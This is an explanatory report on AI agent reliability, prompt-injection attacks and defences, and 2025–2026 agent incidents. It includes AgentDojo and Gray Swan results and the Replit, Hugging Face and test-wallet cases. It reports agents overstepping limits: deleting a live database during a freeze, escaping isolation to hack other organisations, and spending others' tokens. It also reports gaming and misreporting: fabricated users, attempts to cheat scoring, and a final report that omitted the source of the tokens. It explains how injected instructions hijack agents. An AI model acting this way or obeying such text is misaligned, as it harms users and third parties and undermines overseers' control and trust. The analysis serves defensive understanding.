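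Recent models did become more reliable in some ways, breaking fewer rules and stating confidence closer to their actual success rate. But their confidence scores didn't become consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and on GAIA some recent models did worse at this. This matters for teams like the one that built the insurance agent, because an agent's average confidence can match its overall success rate even when its wrong answers get high confidence scores.

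Greater capability can make an agent less consistent. If an old model succeeds on a task 5% of the time and a new one succeeds 50% of the time, consistency falls from 0.81 to zero on Rabanser and colleagues' measure, $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is because the old model almost always fails, while the new one fails only half the time. An employer who sees the new model succeed once may therefore trust it too much. In these tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

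Another likely reason is that developers have mostly measured and advertised average scores. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that confidence and rule-following improved because developers worked on them deliberately. If so, consistency could improve quickly once developers work on it deliberately too.

As an agent's success rate approaches 100%, its results must also become more consistent. An agent that averages 99% must score at least 0.96 for consistency of outcome, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at a task eight times in a row, must be at least 92%. So agents may have become more useful despite slow progress on Rabanser and colleagues' combined score. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 50% to 90%, its pass^8 rises from 0.4% to 43%. For an employer, pass^k is often the better measure, because an agent can't score well on it by failing every time.

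The study is also limited to two tests and one agent design for each, and it leaves out the strongest models of autumn 2026. Those models may be more consistent, but the Remote Labor Index can't show whether they are because it doesn't report repeated runs.

### What the tests leave out

Xu and colleagues tested agents on copies of websites, as did XLANG Lab, which built its own versions of 31 services because real sites change their layout and block automated visitors. Using copies makes the test fair and repeatable but removes obstacles that browser agents meet every day. Live accounts also contain years of old messages and half-finished work, and other people may be changing the same records.

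The tests often simulate the people an agent would deal with, or leave them out. The simulated customer in τ-bench accepted the wrong lamp without checking its features, though a real customer might have noticed. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require conversations with the client. None of the results in this section measure what happens when an attacker tries to mislead the agent.

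Controlled tests can make agents look worse than they would be at work, because a company can give its agent better tools or restrict it to tasks it does well, and because flawed answer keys can count correct work as wrong. Tests can also make agents look better than they would be at work because, as Hong and colleagues point out, developers sometimes train models for particular tests, and tests favour tasks that are easy to grade.

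Most importantly, success rates don't measure how much harm mistakes cause. If two agents each pay 90 of 100 invoices correctly, both score 90%, even if one leaves the remaining ten for a clerk while the other leaves nine and sends $50,000 to the wrong company. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, not just its final result.

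A few tests have begun to check whether agents cause harm while completing a task. Rabanser and colleagues looked for broken rules in the airline tasks and found that the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Severe violations were rare, but 130 runs per model are too few to measure the rate of one that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent could publish a project's code as requested while exposing a secret access key stored in one of the files. A check that only confirmed the code was published would count the task as a success.

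## How easily agents can be attacked: security experiments

In 2025, attackers who could try between 10 and 100 times made nearly every leading agent break most of its rules. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting almost no successful attacks on its browser agent. Other companies' models did much worse on a test that several developers helped build. Anthropic attributes its results to training against known attacks and to extra software that checks what its agent reads and does. The underlying weakness remains, because a language model still receives its user's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form.

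### How a prompt injection works

An attack on the manufacturer's agent would use the ordinary agent loop. The program adds the customer's email to the manager's request, and the model processes everything as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts what comes next. If part of the email reads like an instruction, the most likely continuation may be a request to use a tool as the email directs. The program then carries out that request like any other, because a tool request looks the same whether the manager's message or the email prompted it.

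Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its commands and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix. A developer can label an email as data, but the label is just more text for the model to read. It makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but the model may still follow them.

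Security researchers distinguish direct attacks, in which the person talking to the agent tries to manipulate it, from indirect ones, in which the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. An indirect attacker doesn't need access to the agent. If an agent reads a manager's email, for example, anyone who knows the manager's address could try to attack it by sending a message.

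### Why more platforms mean more exposure

An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Access to a mailbox alone can meet all three conditions, because a mailbox holds private messages, accepts text from strangers and sends mail. A less obvious way to send data out is to load an image from a web address, because an attacker can have the agent put stolen data in the address.

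Connecting an agent to several platforms can create the conditions for an attack even when no single platform does. An agent that can read a customer database but can't send mail is fairly safe until it can also browse the web. The number of possible attack routes also grows quickly. If an agent reads outsiders' text on three platforms and can do something harmful on four, an attacker has 12 possible routes. Adding one platform that allows both raises the number to 20. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol for encouraging users to mix tools in this way. He cites a GitHub server that could read public comments, open private code and publish the result.

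The three conditions apply to data theft, but some other attacks need fewer. To redirect the manufacturer's payment, a criminal needs only an agent that reads the email and can send money. In tests reported in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a fake security email led the agent to delete a user's messages without asking, which didn't require sending any data out of the mailbox.

Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on many commercial products. Among the latest that Willison listed in June 2025 was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's emails and documents. It used a flaw that the security company Aim Security called EchoLeak. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could follow those instructions and leak private data without the employee clicking on anything. According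 to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the earlier flaws he had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data left. That removes one of the three conditions, but hidden instructions can still redirect the model as easily as before.

In August 2025, the browser company Brave disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser. TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches a Claude AI agent that lives in Chrome* explains that hidden code on a website could trick Comet's agent into following malicious instructions when it processed the page. A browser agent may be logged in to its user's mail and bank, so one malicious page can endanger unrelated accounts. After OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October, researchers manipulated its agent with a few words hidden in a shared document, according to Fortune (2025). Willison describes an attack by PromptArmor on Google's coding tool Antigravity,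 in which tiny text in an online guide made one agent collect passwords and another send them out through a browser.

These demonstrations prove that the attacks are possible, but a demonstration needs only one success. Measuring how often attacks work requires controlled experiments.

### AgentDojo and the 2025 competition

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first realistic tests of how easily agents can be attacked. It simulated an office, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. It combined 97 tasks for an honest user, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, to make 629 security cases. The attacker's text sat where an outsider could plausibly have put it, for example in an email. A program then checked whether the agent had done the user's task and whether it had done the attacker's.

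The main attack was a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 48% of cases when the message correctly named both the user and the model. A message that named neither succeeded in 46%, so an attacker gained little from researching the victim, but getting the user's name wrong cut the rate to 23%. In the chat service, where outsiders controlled much of what the agent read, attacks succeeded 92% of the time. One attack goal, which required booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal details, was never achieved because the agent often did only half of it. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models couldn't complete the attacker's task.

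AgentDojo used a few prewritten attacks. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which people attacked agents and could change their approach after each failure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports the results. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of these led an agent to break its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

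Roughly one attempt in 29 succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports success rates per session, which were 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The gap was widest for attacks that tried to make agents take forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect ones in 36.8%. Indirect attacks thus worked best at making agents act, and the ability to act is what distinguishes agents from chatbots.

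The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. An amateur would do worse, because the organisers had chosen attacks that already worked. But a criminal can also reuse proven attacks, and those that beat the most resistant models usually beat the others.

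Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer, and giving a model more time to reason made little consistent difference, so companies couldn't expect security to improve just by switching to a better model. Security did improve once developers worked on it directly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, by July 2026 the company's models had been at or near the top score on the competition's benchmark for several releases, and Anthropic had stopped reporting their results.

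Its replacement has 1,130 indirect attacks in 28 new scenarios, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic published these figures and has an interest in them because it makes Claude. It also trains its models on attacks from outside experts, so Claude may have been trained on similar ones. But Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some, which would have helped them in the comparison.

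### Browser agents from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published the longest series of results for a browser agent, Claude in Chrome (originally Claude for Chrome). The first row below comes from the pilot, the second from Anthropic's November 2025 post about its improved defences, and the others from *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

| Published | Attacks used | Model | Success against the model alone | Success with safeguards |
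|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with newer safeguards |

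The rows for Opus 4.5 show that a low success rate in the other rows may mean only that the attacks were weak. In November 2025, the model's safeguards seemed to stop more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against the stronger attacks of 2026, the best safeguards from November 2025 stopped about one in twenty. Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning settings between the tests, which may explain a little of the difference. The 0% for Opus 5 could rise in the same way when testers find better attacks.

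The two rows from August 2026 are better evidence of progress, because both models faced the same set of attacks. But zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. The July results covered 129 test scenarios, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded with all protections switched on. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. In the August tests, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against another model, Claude Fable 5, though Anthropic says the harm would have been minor.

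Outsiders can't make the same comparison for other companies' browser agents. In a comparison of safety documents from June 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connected services and that Google published no injection results. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) does describe how OpenAI trained a model to attack the company's browser agent. The attacking model drafts an injection, receives a simulation of the agent's response, and revises the draft before using it. In one test, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

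OpenAI then trained Atlas's agent against the new attacks. OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before criminals do, because its attacking model could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The post gives examples but no success rate, so readers can't tell from it how much safer the agent became.

### What happens over many attempts

Low success rates can be misleading, because an agent may read thousands of pages and emails. If each attack independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attacks succeeds is

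$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 1% success rate and 100 attacks, this is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Anthropic itself said that a 1% rate left "meaningful risk".

Real results rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula's predictions with four published tests. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the others from Anthropic's July system card.

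| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

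The likely reason is that agents are much easier to attack in some situations than in others. When Anthropic tested how Opus 5 uses a computer, an automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.54% of all attempts, or about 15 times. Every success was in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

A determined attacker would look for that one scenario. He can also practice on his own copy of the product, learn from each failure and use the finished attack only once on the victim. His first real attempt may then be far more likely to succeed than the average attempt in a test. An attack placed on a public web page reaches every agent that reads the page. If 100,000 agents read it and the success rate is 1%, the expected number of victims is 1,000. But many of those agents will run the same model with the same safeguards, so the attack may work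 on most of them or on almost none.

Real attackers also face difficulties that the tests leave out. Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the victim's agent is set up, and repeated attempts may expose the attack. David C advises companies to log failed requests to use tools, since they may come from someone still refining an attack.

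### Training and filters

Developers' first defence is to train the model to ignore planted instructions, which can make attacks much less likely to succeed. In coding tests with the same automated attacker, the success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, although the attacker still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Training doesn't slow the agent down or require any effort from the user, but developers have to keep finding new attacks to train on.

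Defending against these attacks may also lead agents to ignore legitimate instructions. Emails and web pages are full of instructions the user would want the agent to follow, such as a supplier's request to quote an order number. A model that has learned to distrust all of them would be safe but not very useful. For this reason, AgentDyn, a newer test described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties. A low rate of successful attacks alone doesn't show whether an agent can tell helpful instructions from malicious ones.

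Filters are separate programs that scan what the agent reads for attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues tested one that stopped the task whenever it suspected an injection. It cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks. False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. If one web page in 10,000 contains an attack and a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

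Anthropic's filter, which it calls a probe, responds more mildly, by warning the model to be suspicious and, if necessary, to check with the user. An attacker must also get past a second program, which compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match.

Filters also take computing time. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a small filtering model may miss an attack hidden in a puzzle that the main model can solve and obey. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more attacks but make every request slower and more expensive. Willison is sceptical of filters in general. Vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security because attackers can keep trying until one attack gets through.

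### Asking the user to confirm

An agent can also ask its user for permission before it does anything consequential. In the August 2025 pilot, Claude for Chrome asked for permission before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial websites. OpenAI advised Atlas users to check every confirmation request carefully, give narrow instructions and keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible. A logged-out agent can still compare flight prices but can't change the user's booking.

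These restrictions take up the user's time and remove some of the reasons for having an agent. Confirmations also work only if the user reads each request instead of approving it by reflex. In August 2025, Willison called the pilot's 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine how releasing browser agents without complete protection could be wise.

The rollout of Claude in Chrome is some of the clearest evidence that security limited an agent's growth in 2025. Anthropic began with 1,000 users and said it had to fix vulnerabilities before a general release. It cited improved defences when it opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan in November 2025, and it extended the beta to all paid plans in December. It made the agent generally available only in August 2026, again citing its defences, and stopped requiring approval for every action by default. Anthropic may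 have had other reasons for moving slowly, such as the cost of running the agent. But it cited security in advance, then widened access and autonomy as its test results improved, as one would expect if security had been the limit.

### Designs that limit what an attack can do

Training, filters and confirmations are all meant to stop the agent from obeying a hostile instruction. Other designs limit the consequences when it does obey. The simplest one that Debenedetti and colleagues tested made GPT-4o choose its tools before it read anything from outside. An agent that only had to summarise emails would choose the tool for reading mail, so it would have no tool for carrying out a planted instruction to send mail. The share of attacks that succeeded fell to 7.5%.

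This design has almost no drawbacks when the user wants information and the attacker wants an action. It fails when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the test cases. The manufacturer's agent needs the payment tool to pay the genuine invoice, so a criminal can use it too. The design also can't handle tasks where the agent has to read something before it knows what to do.

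CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, goes further in separating instructions from data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, so text in an email cannot add a step to it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns only specific values, such as a date or an amount. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks where each value came from before allowing an action.

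This protection requires the manager to give more specific instructions. If she writes "deal with this email", CaMeL's planner can't determine that the email asks for a meeting and a refund. She would have to ask the agent to book a meeting at the time the customer proposes and pay the attached invoice to the account in the database. That takes her a minute to write, and she has to read the email first, which is part of the work she wanted to delegate. Even then, a criminal could inflate the amount on the invoice. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned in 2024 that separating planning from reading untrusted data still leaves agents open to attacks that only change a value, such as a hotel listing written to make the agent recommend it.

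Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in autumn 2025, allows an agent to do no more than two of the following in one session without supervision: process untrusted text, use private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside world. The rule is broader than Willison's three conditions because it covers harmful actions such as payments as well as data theft. An agent that reads strangers' emails and searches the customer database could work unsupervised if it could only show its results to the manager. If it also sent the payment, it would need her approval. The rule therefore requires supervision for the kind of task that companies advertised in 2025, in which a single agent reads a message, consults private records and acts.

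David C recommends a stricter principle, which Willison and another developer had worked out in an online discussion. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person is allowed to do. Under this rule, after opening the customer's email, the manufacturer's agent could do only what the customer could, so it couldn't edit the database or pay anyone. The Record noted that the proposal's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

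### Whether the problem can be solved

David C believes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, in December 2025, and compared the attack to scams, which people have never eliminated either. The argument is that as long as a model treats everything it reads as text to continue, training can make bad continuations rarer but can't rule them out.

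The results for Opus 5 don't refute this, because they measure success against the attacks that testers knew about in mid-2026, and Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target". But they do challenge the idea that the remaining risk must be too high to accept. Banks offer online payments even though some customers fall for scams, because they can limit the losses. A company could treat its agents the same way if successful attacks were rare and a spending limit kept the loss from each one small.

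Limiting what an agent can do is a stronger reason for optimism, since it doesn't require the model to resist every attack. An agent without a payment tool can't make a fraudulent payment, whatever it reads. David C himself wants developers to put fixed limits on an agent's actions, and to consider not using a language model at all where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. So the main disagreement is about how much useful work agents can do within those limits, not whether models can be fooled.

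Limiting what an agent can do is probably an effective defense when its job is narrow. Many of the production agents that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 already had read-only access or followed a fixed sequence of steps, which would have blocked many of the attacks in AgentDojo. A general browser agent is much harder to restrict, because its users expect it to visit any site and do whatever they ask. Security therefore gave companies more reason to keep agents narrow than to avoid them altogether.

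A developer's careful design also cannot protect people who connect tools themselves. Someone who adds a mail server, a file store and a web browser to the same assistant may create a combination that none of the three vendors tested. Willison advises these users to avoid combining all three of his conditions, which means giving up some of the connections that make an agent useful. David C fears that companies will instead repeat the history of SQL injection, which became common as websites began to rely on databases and declined only after a decade of breaches.

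## What happened when agents failed: incident reports

Only one of the best-known failures of 2025 and 2026 led a company to take its product offline, a chat tool whose access tokens had been stolen. In the other cases, companies mostly kept their agents and limited the agents' access. The longest delays came in 2026 at OpenAI, which twice paused training and shelved a release after unreleased agents went beyond their instructions.

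### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application by describing what he wanted to Replit's coding agent. The agent could edit the application's code and its live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, forbidding changes without his approval, but the agent deleted the database. According to INFORMS's *Five Events That Made AI Agents Real* (2026), it also fabricated thousands of users and gave misleading explanations of what had happened.

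Nobody had attacked the agent. The freeze was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete records, so the data was safe only as long as the model obeyed. Read-only access would have prevented the damage even if the agent ignored the freeze. Lemkin found out quickly because he was working with the agent at the time. It told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

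A programmer can usually discard an agent's bad change, but Replit's agent was working on the live database, not a copy. Replit apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically and to add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. It kept selling the product but limited what the agent could do.

Abigail Wall, who wrote the INFORMS article, runs product development at Runloop.AI, which sells infrastructure for agents. She writes that "Replit" became industry shorthand for requirements such as sandboxes, minimal access and approval before destructive actions. At re:Invent, Amazon's cloud conference, she heard people discussing how to constrain agents rather than whether to use them. Most visitors to such an exhibition have already decided to buy, and Wall's company benefits if they want safer environments. Still, her account fits what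 Pan and colleagues heard from engineers that year.

### The tokens stolen from Salesloft

Salesloft's Drift is a chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift held tokens that let it save information from these chats to those companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. In August 2025, intruders stole the tokens and used them to copy data from the accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

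The intruders used Drift's access tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so their requests to Salesforce looked like they came from an application that customers had approved. No agent misbehaved, and the intruders didn't need to trick a language model. They began copying data around 8 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Investigators later found that the intruders had first entered Salesloft's code repository in March. Salesforce cut off Drift's access, and Salesloft took the tool offline in early September.

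An agent usually needs tokens for more platforms than Drift did, and often needs permission to change data, not just read it. If the company that supplied the manufacturer's agent had 500 customers, each connected to four platforms, it would hold about 2,000 tokens, some of which could be used to send payments. Training the model to resist prompt injection wouldn't protect any of them. Tokens that expire quickly and allow only a few actions would reduce the damage, but an agent that works for hours without its user needs access that lasts. A careful security team could therefore reject an agent even if it thought the model was excellent.

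### OpenClaw's security problems

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent created by the programmer Peter Steinberger, became very popular at the end of January 2026. It ran on the user's own computer and took instructions through messaging apps. Depending on what the user connected, it could read files and email, use online accounts and run commands. A typical installation therefore met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

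Within weeks, security researchers had found installations that strangers could reach over the internet, a serious flaw that could give an outsider control, and hundreds of malicious add-ons in the project's public directory. Because each copy ran on its owner's machine, it was hard to tell how long any user had been exposed or what an attacker had taken.

The developers fixed the flaw and began scanning add-ons. Several technology companies, reportedly including Meta, told employees to keep OpenClaw off their work computers, while individuals kept installing it. These bans are good evidence that security concerns kept some employers from using an agent, because the employers gave that reason at the time. But the bans applied to one unusually permissive product, and a company that banned OpenClaw could still give its programmers Claude Code. The bans also came too late to explain what companies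 did in 2025.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is over whether Perplexity's AI agent may use Amazon's store, not over a mistaken purchase. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the agent's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

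Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its Comet agent covertly entered customers' accounts and created security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to block the agent because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as quoted in The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied partly on the fact that Perplexity had continued after Amazon formally demanded that it stop. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

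On 4 August, Judge Smith, writing for the appeals court, set the order aside in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The reasoning depended on how Comet works, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026). The user's browser communicates with Amazon. The agent sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Perplexity had probably not broken the law against hacking. It also worried that a broader reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

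The ruling covers only the facts then before the court. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts the shop directly might not have the same defence. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court left its decision in place on 10 September.

Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. If Amazon can prove this, the August ruling may carry less weight, because it depended on that behavior.

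At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case was therefore still open 13 months after it began, and the March ban was no longer in force.

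Amazon got a faster result against Meta. It began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on the evening of 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse couldn't see people's passwords or payment methods.

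Amazon objected partly on oversight grounds, which Meta could address by making Muse identify itself. But Amazon also had a commercial objection, that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and it claimed the right to refuse any outside shopping agent, however secure. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that security problems held shopping agents back. It is better evidence that a large platform can restrict an agent overnight if it can recognise the agent's traffic.

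### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI later said that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. One of those organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

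METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to work in isolation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test, another model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

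Some of the test's problems may have been impossible to solve. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents seem to have concluded this themselves and then tried to cheat. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Either way, the agents kept pursuing a good score when they apparently couldn't get one honestly. An office agent could do something similar if asked to reconcile two sets of accounts that didn't match. In TheAgentCompany's simulated office, an agent had already renamed a user because it couldn't find the right colleague.

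The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and announced this the next day, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*.

OpenAI's customers were using agents under different conditions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the safeguards in the company's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards, but a model asked to hack, with fewer restrictions, would plausibly behave worse than one asked to book a flight. The incident is therefore poor evidence about the agents customers had at the time, though it does show that isolating capable agents from one another and from the internet was harder than OpenAI had assumed.

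In a milder case that involved ordinary research, OpenAI told a long-running internal model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model instead submitted them on GitHub, following the public instructions for the benchmark it was working on. As in a prompt injection, outside text overrode the user's request, but there was no attacker.

OpenAI noticed that this model often looked for a way around a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. Persistence helps an agent finish long tasks, but it also makes a badly enforced restriction more dangerous. Better scores on tests such as OSWorld 2.0 could therefore come with more out-of-scope actions.

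### Incidents that came to light months later

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity and found more cases. On 25 September, it disclosed incidents from the summer involving US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for government data but gathered only public information. In another case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. The AI evaluator Transluce also reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

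In another case from developers' research and testing, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government wasn't told until 10 September.

The best-documented of the later cases did almost no damage. An OpenAI research model was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and had to deploy contracts on Sepolia, a test network whose tokens are worthless, but it had no funded wallet. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that the agent checked 362 addresses whose keys were publicly known, found one with enough tokens and spent them. It had considered whether this was ethical and decided that the tokens were effectively abandoned.

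According to Protos, OpenAI concluded that a model may decide an action is harmless and take it without the owner's consent. The agent was right that the tokens had no value, but an employer who gives an agent access to a real account needs it to stay within its authority even when it thinks overstepping would be harmless.

The agent also left the source of the tokens out of its final report, as Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* notes. Someone who read only that report would have seen a completed task, and an automated test that checked only whether the contracts had been deployed would have passed.

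| Incident | What happened | Discovery or response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens | Copying began around 8 August 2025 | Companies cancelled the tokens on 20 August | About 12 days |
| Hugging Face | Attack began on 11 July 2026 | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | Agent accessed it on 18 June 2026 | Government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
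| Test-network wallet | Agent spent the tokens on 26 June 2026 | OpenAI found the incident on 25 September | 91 days |

The intervals don't all measure the same thing. The Medicare interval, for example, may include time between someone discovering the access and telling the government. But the two longest are from cases where nobody outside reported the problem quickly. By contrast, Lemkin was watching his own project, and Hugging Face noticed an attack on its systems. The owner of a wallet full of worthless tokens had little reason to complain, so that incident stayed hidden until OpenAI went looking.

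By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of the increase in reports came about because OpenAI was searching for such incidents, which makes it hard to tell whether they became more common during 2026. OpenAI told Reuters that its review had so far found nothing else as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack, according to PYMNTS.

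### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI delayed some of its work because of these incidents. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August.

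The first pause did not stop other research or work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing, which is small for a company with annualised revenue in the tens of billions. The new monitoring may cost more over time, since OpenAI estimated that it required about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored.

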